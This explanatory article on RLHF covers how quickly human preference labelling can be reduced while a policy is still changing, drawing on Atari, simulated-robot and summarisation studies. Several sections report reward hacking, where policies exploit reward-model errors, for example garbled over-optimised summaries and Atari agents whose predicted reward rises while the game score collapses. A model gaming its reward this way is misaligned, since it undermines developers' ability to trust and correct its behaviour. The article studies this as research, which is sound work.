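# How fast human labelling can decline while a model is still changing

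## Why labels go out of date during training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training an AI model on people's judgements of what it does. Developers use it for behaviour that people can recognise as good but can't define in a formula, such as a clear summary or a helpful answer. Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers usually collect a limited number of judgements, train a second model to imitate them, and use it to score the rest of the first model's outputs.

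A model keeps changing during training, so the human judgements collected at the start may describe behaviour it no longer shows. Developers then have to decide whether to keep paying for new judgements, and how quickly they can cut back while the model is still changing.

### The training loop

The policy is the model in training, which turns inputs into outputs or actions. A label is one human judgement of the policy's behaviour, usually a choice of the better of two outputs. The reward model is a model trained to predict these labels.

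Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) give a good example of the loop in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, where they trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They started from a policy that already imitated human-written summaries. The policy wrote summaries of a post, and people read two at a time and picked the better one. The researchers fitted a reward model to those choices, then trained the policy by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring outputs less likely. The reward model supplies all the scores at this stage, so no person needs to read the summaries. The loop can then begin again, with people comparing the new policy's summaries.

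The reward model gives each output a single number. To connect these numbers to people's choices, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. If R(A) and R(B) are the scores of two outputs for the same input, then

P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(A) − R(B)))

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both would change nothing. A difference of 1 gives a 73% chance that a person prefers A. Equal scores would give 50%, and a difference of 3 would give 95%. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the person's actual choice. With a difference of 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if they picked B. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over all labels.

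Most pipelines also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point. They measure the distance by Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Stiennon and colleagues explain that one purpose of this KL penalty is to stop the policy from producing outputs too different from those the reward model has seen.

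### How training finds the reward model's errors

A reward model fitted to the starting policy's outputs is usually most accurate on outputs of that kind. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) points out that training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score text unlike its own training data. Training also favours outputs that score well, whether they are good or the reward model overrates them. The reward model's errors therefore do more harm than they would if the policy produced overrated outputs only at random.

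*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works out a simple case in which the score equals true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. If the noise varies as much as the quality does, only half of any rise in the score comes from better quality, so true quality still improves, but more slowly than the score suggests.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers, because human labels are expensive, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. When a policy was then trained on a smaller model's scores, the large model's score for the policy's outputs first rose and then fell. The curve R(d) = d(α − β log d) fitted these results well, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α reflects the early gain and β reflects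 how quickly the gain turns into loss. In this setup, a KL penalty did not improve the curve and had much the same effect as stopping training early.

Gao and colleagues suspect that β comes mostly from outputs outside the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better among the labelled outputs, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher, and the policy would write longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen such over-long answers in other experiments.

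This is called reward hacking, where the policy raises the reward model's score while its behaviour gets worse by human judgement. Stiennon and colleagues observed it with human judges. Light training improved the summaries, but under heavy training the reward model's scores eventually became negatively correlated with people's preferences. Asked to summarise a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, one over-trained policy produced a garbled complaint about a "28yo dude" who "stubbornly postponees" his hobby. Some of the same misspelt phrases appeared in its summaries of unrelated posts, which suggests that it had found strings of words the reward model overrated.

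A policy can change during training without hacking its reward. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that stayed reliable for 100 training steps on tasks with an answer key, against which all 25,600 outputs could be checked. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. But 100 steps is a short run, and the correctness of an answer is probably a steadier target than the quality of a summary. Labels likely go out of date at quite different speeds on different tasks.

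### A summariser that learns to copy

A summariser might start out copying a sentence from its source now and then. The copied sentences are accurate because the source is, but the summariser's own sentences often get facts wrong, so people comparing two summaries rightly tend to pick the one with the copied sentence. The reward model learns from these choices to score copying highly, and the summariser copies more until it does little else. The reward model then has to compare two summaries made entirely of copied sentences, one that captures the point of the article and one that misses it. It was trained on almost no such pairs, and it scores both summaries highly because both are copied.

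In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), the starting model opened its summary with the same three words as the source for 1.3% of Reddit posts and 10.4% of news articles. After training with 60,000 labels, it did so for 28.3% and 77.6%, and it copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers judged 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the starting model.

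Old labels cannot fully explain the copying. Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the current policy's outputs throughout that run, and the labellers kept approving of the copying. They preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the news articles. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none to penalise copying. The researchers also suspected that some labellers looked for copied text as a quick test of accuracy.

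New labels can train a reward model on outputs it has never scored before, but they cannot correct flaws in how people judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a related limit in their own experiments, where using a simulated labeller cannot reveal any gap between what people choose and what they actually want.

### Covariate shift and concept drift

In the imaginary example, the outputs changed while the standard for judging them stayed the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift. If x is the thing to be judged, here an input together with two outputs, and y is the right judgement of it, then covariate shift means that the distribution P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Under concept drift, P(y|x) changes, so the same pair of outputs now deserves a different judgement. *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) makes the same distinction,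 using the terms "virtual drift" and "real concept drift", but the survey *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to both.

The difference between concept drift and covariate shift affects what a developer can do with old labels. Concept drift occurs if, for example, the developer rewrites the instructions halfway through training so that labellers must penalise copying. Some of the old labels are then wrong, and the developer has to discard or redo them. Under covariate shift, all the old labels stay correct, because a person who sensibly preferred one summary to another in January should still prefer it in June, even if the policy now writes different summaries.

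Even when old labels are still correct, a reward model trained on them can misjudge the new policy's outputs. Real reward models have limited capacity, and fitting makes them most accurate where the labelled outputs are most common. A model that could reproduce human judgement exactly would, given enough old labels, also get the new outputs right, provided the old policy had at least some chance of producing them.

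Suppose, for example, that the first two copied sentences each add a point of quality to a summary, and every further one takes a point away. Quality is then 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, −1 for summaries with zero to five copied sentences. Suppose also that the reward model can only fit a straight line. If nearly all the labelled summaries contain two copied sentences or fewer, the best line rises one point per sentence and fits them almost perfectly. But it predicts a quality of 5 for a summary with five copied sentences, whose real quality is −1. More labels on summaries with two copied sentences or fewer would barely change the line. Labels on summaries with three to five would tilt it downwards, making it right for the current policy but wrong for the old one.

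In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) give a general argument that labels on the starting policy's outputs go out of date, even if there are unlimited labels. The reward model that best fits those outputs can do no better on the current policy's outputs than one fitted directly to the current policy's outputs. It typically does worse from the second training step onwards, though reweighting the old labels can reduce the error. In a small demonstration, a reward model with four hidden units became less accurate as the policy changed, and the true reward improved at first and then got worse.

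How much damage this does depends on how much the policy has changed and on the reward model's capacity. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) expresses the first dependence as an error bound. On the second, Gao and colleagues found that β shrank steadily as they made the reward model larger, as one would expect if larger models have to compromise less.

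### How many labels, when, and on which outputs

A developer must decide how many labels to buy, when to buy them, and which outputs to show people. Comparisons between pipelines often fail to separate the effects of these decisions. If a model improves after its developer switches to fresh labels, the cause may be that the labels are fresh or that there are more of them.

Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. With many more comparisons, the returns diminish. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) show in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Their experiments ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase that raises √log M only from about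 2.5 to 3.6. They advise letting K grow in step with log M, since a policy that moves further risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

All of those comparisons came from one fixed policy, and a large reward model again labelled them in place of people. The result therefore shows what a developer can achieve with old labels, but leaves open what the same number of labels could achieve if they were spread over training.

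That is the question of timing. The labelling rate is the number of labels collected per unit of training, for example per million steps or per week, and the labelling schedule is the rule that sets this rate as training goes on. Take a budget of 60,000 labels:

- Offline labelling: people provide all 60,000 before anyone optimises the policy.
- Batch labelling: people provide them in rounds, say six rounds of 10,000. Each round covers outputs of the latest policy, and retraining happens between rounds.
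- Online labelling: people provide them throughout training, always on outputs of the current policy.

Papers use different terms for batch labelling. Stiennon and colleagues call their own rounds "offline", while Gao and colleagues call periodic relabelling "online".

Label age is the amount of training that has passed since the policy produced the labelled output. Under offline labelling, every label gets older until training ends. Batch and online labelling keep adding new labels, but developers usually keep the old ones in the training data, so the average age can still rise. It rises faster if the labelling rate falls.

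Gao and colleagues use their curve to estimate how much renewing the reward model improves the true score. Covering the same distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, should add β·d·log k to the final true score. By this estimate, going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which may not hold if the rounds have to share a fixed number of labels.

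Developers cannot freely choose when to collect labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over six weeks; a small contract costs around $500,000. Developers must book work in high-demand areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. By the time a reward model visibly starts to fail, it may be too late to order labels for that training run.

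Developers also choose which outputs people label. An output is on-policy if the current version of the policy produced it, although Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use the term more loosely, for outputs from the same family of models. Developers can also mix sources, as Stiennon and colleagues did when they showed people summaries by the current policy, the initial policy, various baselines and the original human writers.

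Another option is active selection, which means choosing the outputs whose labels should improve the reward model most. A common approach is to choose pairs that the reward model scores almost equally. This can save labels, but it misses pairs where the reward model strongly favours the wrong output. In the copying example, the straight line scores a summary with five copied sentences three points above one with two. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a 95% predicted probability that the first summary is preferred, although it is the worse one. A rule that selects only near-ties would leave this pair unlabelled.

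## Atari and simulated robots, 2017 to 2018: a labelling rate that falls as training proceeds

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between short video clips in place of a score. They collected labels throughout training but lowered the rate over time.

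These policies started from random behaviour, so they had further to change than a summariser that already imitates human writing. In the tennis-like game Pong, an untrained policy misses most balls and rarely gets into a long rally, so people comparing its clips have little chance to judge how it plays one. As the policy improves, it reaches situations that no one has labelled.

People compared two clips at a time, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better one, declared a tie or said they couldn't tell, and the researchers left out the pairs people couldn't judge. The reward model scored each moment of a clip, and the researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to compare the two clips' totals. Labelling was online, meaning that people kept comparing clips while the policy and the reward model trained.

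The games and robot tasks have a true score, which the researchers hid from the policy and used to measure the results. In many experiments, they also replaced the people with a program that produced synthetic labels by always preferring the clip with the higher true score.

On eight robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched policies trained on the true score. Seven Atari games took 5,500 human labels each, with more mixed results. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made score. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the backflip took about 900 labels and less than an hour of a person's time, for about 70 hours of simulated experience.

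### Many labels at the start, then fewer

For the robot tasks, people gave 25% of the labels before training began, comparing clips of a policy that acted at random. In a run with 700 labels, that makes 175. After T frames of training, the labelling rate was proportional to

2,000,000 / (T + 2,000,000)

The fraction equals 1 at the start, a half after 2 million frames and a tenth after 18 million.

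For Atari, people gave 500 labels at the start. The researchers then lowered the rate every 5 million frames, keeping it roughly proportional to

5,000,000 / (T + 5,000,000)

The constant, 2 million or 5 million, determines how long the rate stays high. Once T is much larger than the constant, doubling it roughly halves the rate.

Christiano and colleagues called this "label annealing". They wanted a good reward model from the start, but they also needed to adapt it as the policy learned and reached new situations. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on the first 500 labels before the policy began to learn, because a policy trained early on with a poor reward model might learn bad behaviour that it could not later unlearn.

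Labels were already a large part of the cost. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

### How fast the rate falls

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of schedule on nine Atari games. In most of the experiments, the policy first learned to imitate recordings of an expert player. In the full schedule, people or a program gave 6,800 labels, 500 at the start and 6,300 over 50 million steps of training. Each step is one action by the policy and lasts four frames of the game.

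These totals are enough to work out the rate. Suppose that it falls smoothly, measure T in millions of steps, and let c be the rate at the start of training, in labels per million steps. The rate after T million steps is then 5c/(T + 5), and the number of labels collected by that point is

5c × ln((T + 5)/5)

At T = 50 this comes to 5c × ln 11, or about 12c. Setting it equal to the total of 6,300 labels gives c ≈ 525. The rate therefore falls from about 525 labels per million steps to about 48 (525 × 5/55). Half of the labels have been collected by step 11.6 million, when (T + 5)/5 equals the square root of 11. The first 5 million steps get about 1,820 labels, and the last 5 million get about 250.

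| Stretch of training (million steps) | Labels collected | Rate at the end of the stretch (labels per million steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1,821 | 263 |
| 5 to 15 | 1,821 | 131 |
| 15 to 35 | 1,821 | 66 |
| 35 to 50 | 837 | 48 |

Each of the first three stretches gets the same number of labels, although each is twice as long as the one before. The total therefore grows with the logarithm of the training time. Extending the run from 50 to 100 million steps would take about 1,700 more labels. Keeping the initial rate for all 50 million steps would have taken about 26,000 labels.

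As the labelling rate falls, people see less of what the policy does. A label covers two clips of 25 steps each, so people see about 2.6% of the policy's steps at the start of training and 0.24% at the end. If a new bad habit appeared in one clip in a hundred and clips were chosen at random, people would see it about ten times per million steps at the initial rate and about once at the final rate.

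Ibarz and colleagues also tried cutting the whole schedule by factors of 2, 4 and 6, to 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. The smallest schedule ends with about 8 labels per million steps. About 1,000 labels were enough to beat pure imitation of the expert in seven of the nine games. With the expert recordings, more labels helped in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert, but not in Enduro. Without them, halving the labels from 6,800 to 3,400 lowered the Breakout score from 100 to 40 but raised the Q\*bert score from 5,800 to 7,800. Each condition had three runs, so some of these differences may be chance.

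All four schedules have the same shape, so the comparison measures the effect of having fewer labels overall. It doesn't test whether the same labels would have helped more later in training.

### How old the labels get

In the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues kept only the last 3,000 labels in a buffer, which the reward model cycled through continuously. They expected that new labels, which might reflect a change in the policy's behaviour, would otherwise carry too little weight once the total became large.

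A buffer of fixed size holds older and older labels as the labelling rate falls. An Atari run with 5,500 labels has 5,000 after the initial batch. The paper gives the schedule in frames and the length of the run in timesteps. If the two are the same unit, as in Ibarz and colleagues' version of the formula, the number of labels still to come after frame T million is

(5,000 / ln 11) × ln(55/(T + 5))

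This equals 3,000 at T ≈ 8, so at the end of a 50-million-frame run the buffer reaches back to about frame 8 million. Its oldest labels are then about 42 million frames old, compared with about 23 million halfway through the run. The average age of the labels in the buffer at the end is about 26 million frames.

With a constant rate, the last 3,000 labels would go back only to frame 20 million, and their average age would be 15 million frames. To go back no further under the declining schedule, the researchers would have had to shrink the buffer to about 1,640 labels, leaving the reward model with only a little over half as much data.

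New labels also became scarce compared with the amount of retraining. The reward model typically trained on one label for every ten timesteps, so a pass through a full buffer took 30,000 timesteps. By the end of the run, a new label arrived about every 26,000 timesteps, so the reward model retrained on nearly all of its old labels for each new one.

Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and sampled from all of them equally. By the end of a full run, the average label was about 35 million steps old, and only 8% of the labels came from the last 10 million steps. The old labels were still correct, since the rules of a game do not change during training. Covariate shift is still a risk, because a small reward model may fit the many old clips well and the few new ones poorly. But old labels also protect against forgetting, which matters because a policy can return to earlier mistakes. Neither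 paper compared keeping all the labels with keeping only recent ones.

### When people provide the labels

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to label clips, and the contractors signed up for time slots in a spreadsheet. They worked at uneven rates, so the labelling rate followed the planned decline only approximately, whereas a program can follow it exactly. Meanwhile, the policy kept training. If a contractor takes a break and then labels several hundred clips at once, those clips may all show much the same behaviour, while the behaviour during the break goes unlabelled.

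An Atari run took about a day, or roughly 2 million timesteps an hour. The instructions let contractors start up to 30 minutes before or after their slot. In 30 minutes the policy could train for another million timesteps, which under the schedule would need about 380 labels at the start of training but only about 40 at the end. The same delay is therefore more disruptive early on, when the policy is probably also changing fastest.

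In Atari, human labels often worked only as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues say this may be because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with one another, or labelled at an uneven pace, which can concentrate labels on a narrow range of situations. They did not separate these causes, and they ran each human experiment only once. However, they attribute irregular progress on Hopper, one of the robot tasks, to a contractor who departed from the usual labelling schedule.

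In their human experiments, Ibarz and colleagues had people label clips at regular intervals of about six hours. The policy trained for about 1.2 million steps in each interval. If the batches followed the smooth schedule, the first after the initial batch would have had about 565 labels and the last about 58. At the paper's figure of 750 labels an hour, those two batches would have taken about 45 minutes and under five minutes to label.

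A full run would then need about nine hours of labelling, spread over more than ten days. The labeller has to stay available for the whole run, even though there is little left to do. This schedule is close to batch labelling in about 40 small rounds.

### Which clips people see

Both groups hoped that active selection would make each label more informative. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different samples of the labels. They drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, had each model predict which clip a person would prefer, and showed people the pairs on which the predictions differed most.

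In some tasks, choosing pairs by estimated uncertainty did worse than choosing them at random. Christiano and colleagues call their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation, and say that ideally each pair should be chosen by the expected value of the information it would provide. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement over random choice, and training several reward models slowed the updates, so they went back to a single reward model and random clips.

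Neither paper establishes why active selection failed. *Learning from human preferences*, an independent reproduction of the 2017 system, also had more success with random clips in early experiments. The project notes suggest that asking about the most uncertain clips may put too much weight on strange behaviour and too little on common behaviour. If so, active selection is a poor substitute for a higher labelling rate, because a sample of unusual clips misrepresents the policy's current behaviour.

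Choosing the most uncertain pairs does sometimes help. In *LEMUR* (2026), which covers reward models trained on the preferences of several simulated teachers, it gave a modest gain over random choice with the same number of labels. The amount of behaviour each label covered mattered much more.

### What happens when the labels stop

Christiano and colleagues tested collecting all the labels at the start of training, with 700 synthetic labels for each robot task and 5,000 for each Atari game. The resulting policies performed poorly. In Pong, the policy sometimes avoided losing points but did not score, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

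A likely explanation is that an untrained player loses many points and wins few, so its clips show clearly that missing the ball is bad but offer few examples showing that getting it past the opponent is good. Christiano and colleagues similarly suggest that the reward model captured only part of the true reward because the situations the policy encountered changed during training. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) adds that the reward model can then overrate situations that no one has labelled.

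Ibarz and colleagues also tested a reward model trained on many more labels. They took it from a successful run with the full schedule, which had supplied 6,800 labels, then froze it and used it to train a new policy from scratch. In no game did the new policy do significantly better than one trained alongside its reward model, and in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. This was reward hacking, with the predicted reward rising dramatically while the game score collapsed.

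The reward models matched the true score better over long stretches of play than over short ones, and Ibarz and colleagues think this made some games exploitable. For example, if a reward model gives credit slightly before the policy scores a point, the policy may be able to collect that credit repeatedly without scoring.

If labelling continues, people can see such behaviour and rate it lower once it becomes common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. With continued labelling, the score sometimes dropped while the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily. They conclude that keeping people involved during training is effective against reward hacking in Atari games.

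That conclusion needs qualifying because most of the labels came from a program that knew the true score. Human labellers in Pong and Breakout prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. More labels of the same kind would have reinforced that incentive.

The frozen test is also harder than ending labelling late in a run, because a new policy starts with behaviour that the old one stopped showing long ago, and it may improve by a different route. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, studied this problem in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. They kept the number of labels the same but varied how long the policy trained between rounds of labelling, for a total of between 1 and 8 million timesteps. With more training, the original policy did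 better, but new policies trained on its frozen reward model did worse.

The labelled clips from the longest runs mostly showed good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward model fitted this behaviour too closely and was a poor guide for a policy that could not yet run. They did not see the same trend in small grid worlds, so the trend may depend on the task. In one grid world, averaging five reward models removed the failures, because the average score was less likely to be very high for an unfamiliar situation.

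A reward model can therefore be good enough for the policy it was trained with and still fail for a new one. The failures in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye show that 6,800 labels did not produce a reward model that works for every policy. Neither group tested how much worse the original policy would have done if labelling had ended earlier, for example at step 40 million.

### A schedule without a test

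The Pong result is good evidence against collecting every label at the start, but weak evidence for any particular rate of decline. Christiano and colleagues tested six changes to their method: choosing clips at random, using a single reward model, collecting all labels at the start, removing one of the safeguards against overfitting, replacing clips with single moments, and training on true scores instead of comparisons. None of these tests compared the declining rate with a constant one, and neither did Ibarz and colleagues.

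A constant labelling rate can work. *Learning from human preferences*, a programmer's version of the original method, used one and chose clips at random. It trained one policy with synthetic labels to play Pong and another with human labels to drive alongside the other cars in Enduro. But it also left out several other parts of the original method, and it did not include a run with a declining rate for comparison.

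*rl-teacher*, an open-source version of the 2017 paper's system, reduces the rate of synthetic labelling exponentially. The total number of labels therefore approaches a fixed limit however long training lasts, whereas under the paper's original formula it keeps growing slowly. For human labels, the software requests a new comparison every few seconds, and the example in its instructions includes no decline in that rate.

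imitation's *Preference Comparisons*, the documentation of a software library for this kind of training, lists a declining schedule called "hyperbolic" as the default. The source code, imitation's *preference comparisons*, defines its rate as proportional to 1/(1 + t), where t is the fraction of training completed. This looks like the 2017 formula but falls much more slowly. The rate only halves over a run, whereas in the Atari schedule it falls to an eleventh. After the initial batch, the library's default collects 58% of the labels in the first half of training, compared with 75% for the Atari schedule. By default, the library also keeps all the labels.

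The imitation library requests fewer labels later in training on the stated assumption that the policy is better and more stable by then. The theory of learning a moving target gives one way to work out when a falling rate is enough, but it is hard to guarantee in advance that the policy will be stable. In Breakout, the score depends greatly on whether the policy learns to knock a tunnel through the wall of bricks and bounce the ball around behind it. If it learns to do this only late in training, its behaviour changes sharply when the labelling rate is lowest.

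## Comparing schedules that use the same number of labels

Neither of the Atari papers compared its declining rate with a constant one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) made that comparison in *B-Pref*, using simulated robots. Their constant, declining and increasing schedules all used the same total number of labels, so any lasting difference in results would come from timing.

### Three schedules with the same total

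The policies learned with PEBBLE, an algorithm that three of the same researchers also published in 2021. It works in four steps:

1. The policy explores without any labels. It earns a reward for reaching situations unlike those it has already visited, so the first clips show more varied behaviour than a random policy would produce.
2. At regular intervals, a labeller compares pairs of clips from a store of the policy's past experience, and the reward model trains on the answers.
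3. The updated reward model rescores everything in the store.
4. The policy trains on the rescored experience and adds new experience to the store. The process then returns to step 2.

In the schedule test, the labeller was a program that always picked the clip with the higher true score. The benchmark has four tasks: a two-legged and a four-legged robot learn to walk, and a robot arm learns to press a button and to sweep an object into place. Lee and colleagues ran each schedule ten times.

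The declining rate was roughly proportional to T/(t + T), where t is the time since training began and T is a constant. This is the same form as in the Atari papers. The increasing rate was roughly proportional to (t + T)/T. The declining schedule started with twice as many labels per session as the constant one, and the increasing schedule with half as many. For a walking robot trained with 1,000 labels, the first session would have had 200 labels under the declining schedule, 100 under the constant one and 50 under the increasing one.

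These starting points are enough to estimate the rest of each schedule, assuming the rates followed the formulas smoothly. The table gives each rate as a multiple of the constant rate.

| Schedule | Rate at the start | Rate at the end | Share of labels in the first half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Declining | 2 | 0.57 | 65% |
| Increasing | 0.5 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Atari, 2018, for comparison | 4.2 | 0.38 | 75% |

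Lee and colleagues found "no big gain" from the declining or increasing schedule in most of the tasks, and judged both less effective than a constant rate. They suggested that a schedule adapted during training might do better, but did not test one. Their declining schedule fell much less steeply than the Atari one, so the result is weak evidence about steep declines.

### Why this test may hide the effect of timing

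Rescoring makes PEBBLE less sensitive to when labels arrive, because a late label also corrects the scores of earlier experience, and the policy can then learn from that experience again. Christiano and colleagues' method trained the policy only on its latest behaviour, so the policy could not learn again from earlier experience with corrected scores.

The labeller's perfect accuracy probably helps too. A few correct labels on a new behaviour may be enough to correct its score. People make mistakes, and if only five labels cover the new behaviour, one mistake makes a fifth of them wrong. Policies often did badly with a simulated labeller in B-Pref that gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, but the schedule test did not use that labeller.

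The runs were also short. The standard setting for the four-legged robot was 200 labels every 30,000 timesteps, so a budget of 2,000 labels ran out after about 300,000 timesteps. An Atari run lasted 50 million timesteps, which leaves much more time for the policy to change while few new labels arrive.

A late label in this test could still describe early behaviour, because the clips came from the whole store. A clip chosen at random for labelling after t timesteps is t/2 timesteps old on average. Collecting more of the labels late in training therefore shifts them only partly towards recent behaviour, and the three schedules produce more similar labels than one would expect from their rates.

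### Labels that miss the current policy

Hu, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that choosing clips from the whole store wastes labels. Active selection is usually designed to improve the reward model across all possible behaviour, but the policy needs accurate scores only for the situations it encounters. A label about keeping a distance from people does little to help a robot learn to grasp blocks, even if the reward model is very uncertain about that distance. They call this mismatch query-policy misalignment, where a query is a request for a label.

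They demonstrated it on a simple task in which a point must cross a square to reach a goal. They ran PEBBLE with two common selection rules, choosing clips at random and choosing those on which several reward models disagreed. Under both rules, most of the chosen clips showed places that the current policy was unlikely to visit. Choosing recent clips led to much better performance. The resulting reward model differed from the true reward but penalised detours more strictly, which made it more useful for learning the route.

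Their method, QPA (query-policy alignment), changes PEBBLE in two places:

1. The policy acts, and its most recent experience goes into a small separate store.
2. The labeller compares pairs of clips from the small store only.
3. The reward model trains on the new labels together with the old ones, then rescores the policy's past experience.
4. The policy trains on a mixture of experience from the whole store and recent experience, so it gets more practice in situations where the reward model should be most accurate.

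Recording new clips just for labelling would match the current policy exactly but take extra simulation time, so the small store is a compromise. QPA limits how old a clip can be when it is labelled, but it keeps the labels it has already collected.

On walking and running tasks, Hu and colleagues found that using recent clips alone worked better than choosing 20% or 50% of the clips from the whole store and the rest from the recent one. Older clips could contain good behaviour that the current policy doesn't show, but the researchers explain that a search through old experience finds it only by chance and uses up labels.

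A later comparison was less favourable to QPA. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) compared PEBBLE and QPA with equal numbers of labels on six simulated robot tasks, running each five times. The table shows the average true score at the end of training, out of 1,000.

| Task | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 246 | 627 |
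| Two-legged robot, standing | 154 | 215 |
| Cheetah, running | 464 | 502 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 107 | 59 |
| Four-legged robot, running | 215 | 63 |
| Humanoid, standing | 30 | 6 |

Scores varied widely, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. But the split is similar for the area under the learning curve, which reflects performance over the whole of training. QPA's area was nearly three times PEBBLE's for two-legged walking and about half of PEBBLE's on both four-legged tasks.

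A possible explanation is that a four-legged robot takes longer to learn to do anything well. Its recent clips may all show similar failures, while the whole store still contains varied behaviour from the exploration stage. Kharyal and colleagues did not test this explanation. QPA may also need different settings for different tasks.

Ackermann and colleagues argue that a reward model does best when it is fitted to the current policy's outputs, but they assume unlimited labels. With only a few hundred or a few thousand labels, varied old clips may sometimes be more useful than new clips that resemble each other.

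### A declining schedule for ratings

Kharyal and colleagues' method, R4, uses ratings instead of comparisons. The labeller watches one clip at a time and puts it in a category such as bad, neutral or good. To train the reward model, R4 takes one clip from each category, ranks the clips by predicted score and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and rating. If three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 but the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the penalty is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67.

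R4 collects labels frequently at the start of training and less often later. Kharyal and colleagues give two reasons. Early labels steer the reward model away from its random starting values. Longer gaps later give the policy more time to adapt to each new reward model, so the next clips are more informative. On this view, a low labelling rate late in training has a benefit beyond saving labels.

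The schedule was tested separately from R4's other main addition, a rule that takes a third of its clips from the 30% of recent recordings with the highest predicted scores. In two of three tasks, R4 did about as well with either addition alone as with both, though using both gave small but consistent improvements. The declining schedule therefore helped a little, but the selection rule could largely replace it.

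With the same schedule, results for the competing methods, which included PEBBLE and QPA, stayed about the same or got worse, so Kharyal and colleagues used a constant labelling rate for them in the main comparison.

The difference may arise because an early rating gives the reward model more information than an early comparison. Forty ratings can order up to 780 pairs of clips, minus any ties, whereas 40 comparisons directly order only 40 pairs. R4 also uses finer categories for its first 40 ratings, to distinguish between degrees of bad behaviour. Collecting many ratings early may therefore produce a good reward model quickly, while collecting many comparisons early brings less benefit and leaves fewer labels for later behaviour. Kharyal and colleagues did not test this explanation either. A program produced all the ratings in the schedule test, and their study with eight human participants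 used a fixed set of clips, so it gives no evidence about timing.

### How much behaviour each label covers

Equal numbers of labels can also provide very different amounts of information. *LEMUR* found that clip length mattered more than clip selection. It compared clips of 50 steps, 35 steps and a single step on a running task, with 300 labels from each simulated teacher. Policies trained using the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps. Those trained using 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

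But longer clips also take longer to watch. At two clips per comparison, 300 labels cover 30,000 steps of behaviour with the longest clips and only 600 with the shortest. A developer who pays by the hour would pay more for the labels on longer clips. Comparisons between ratings and preferences have the same problem, because a person has to watch two clips to give a preference but only one to give a rating.

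LEMUR is also relevant to query-policy misalignment, because none of its labels covered the current policies' behaviour. It collected labels throughout training, but all the clips came from an exploration stage before the policies began to learn the task. On the running task, the policies still reached more than 90% of the return of policies trained on the true rewards. Early clips can evidently be enough if they are varied and the task is simple.

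### Splitting a budget between two stages of training

Developers of language models also make a coarser decision about timing when they split a budget between examples for the first stage of training and labels for the second. They usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and then move on to reinforcement learning or training on preferences.

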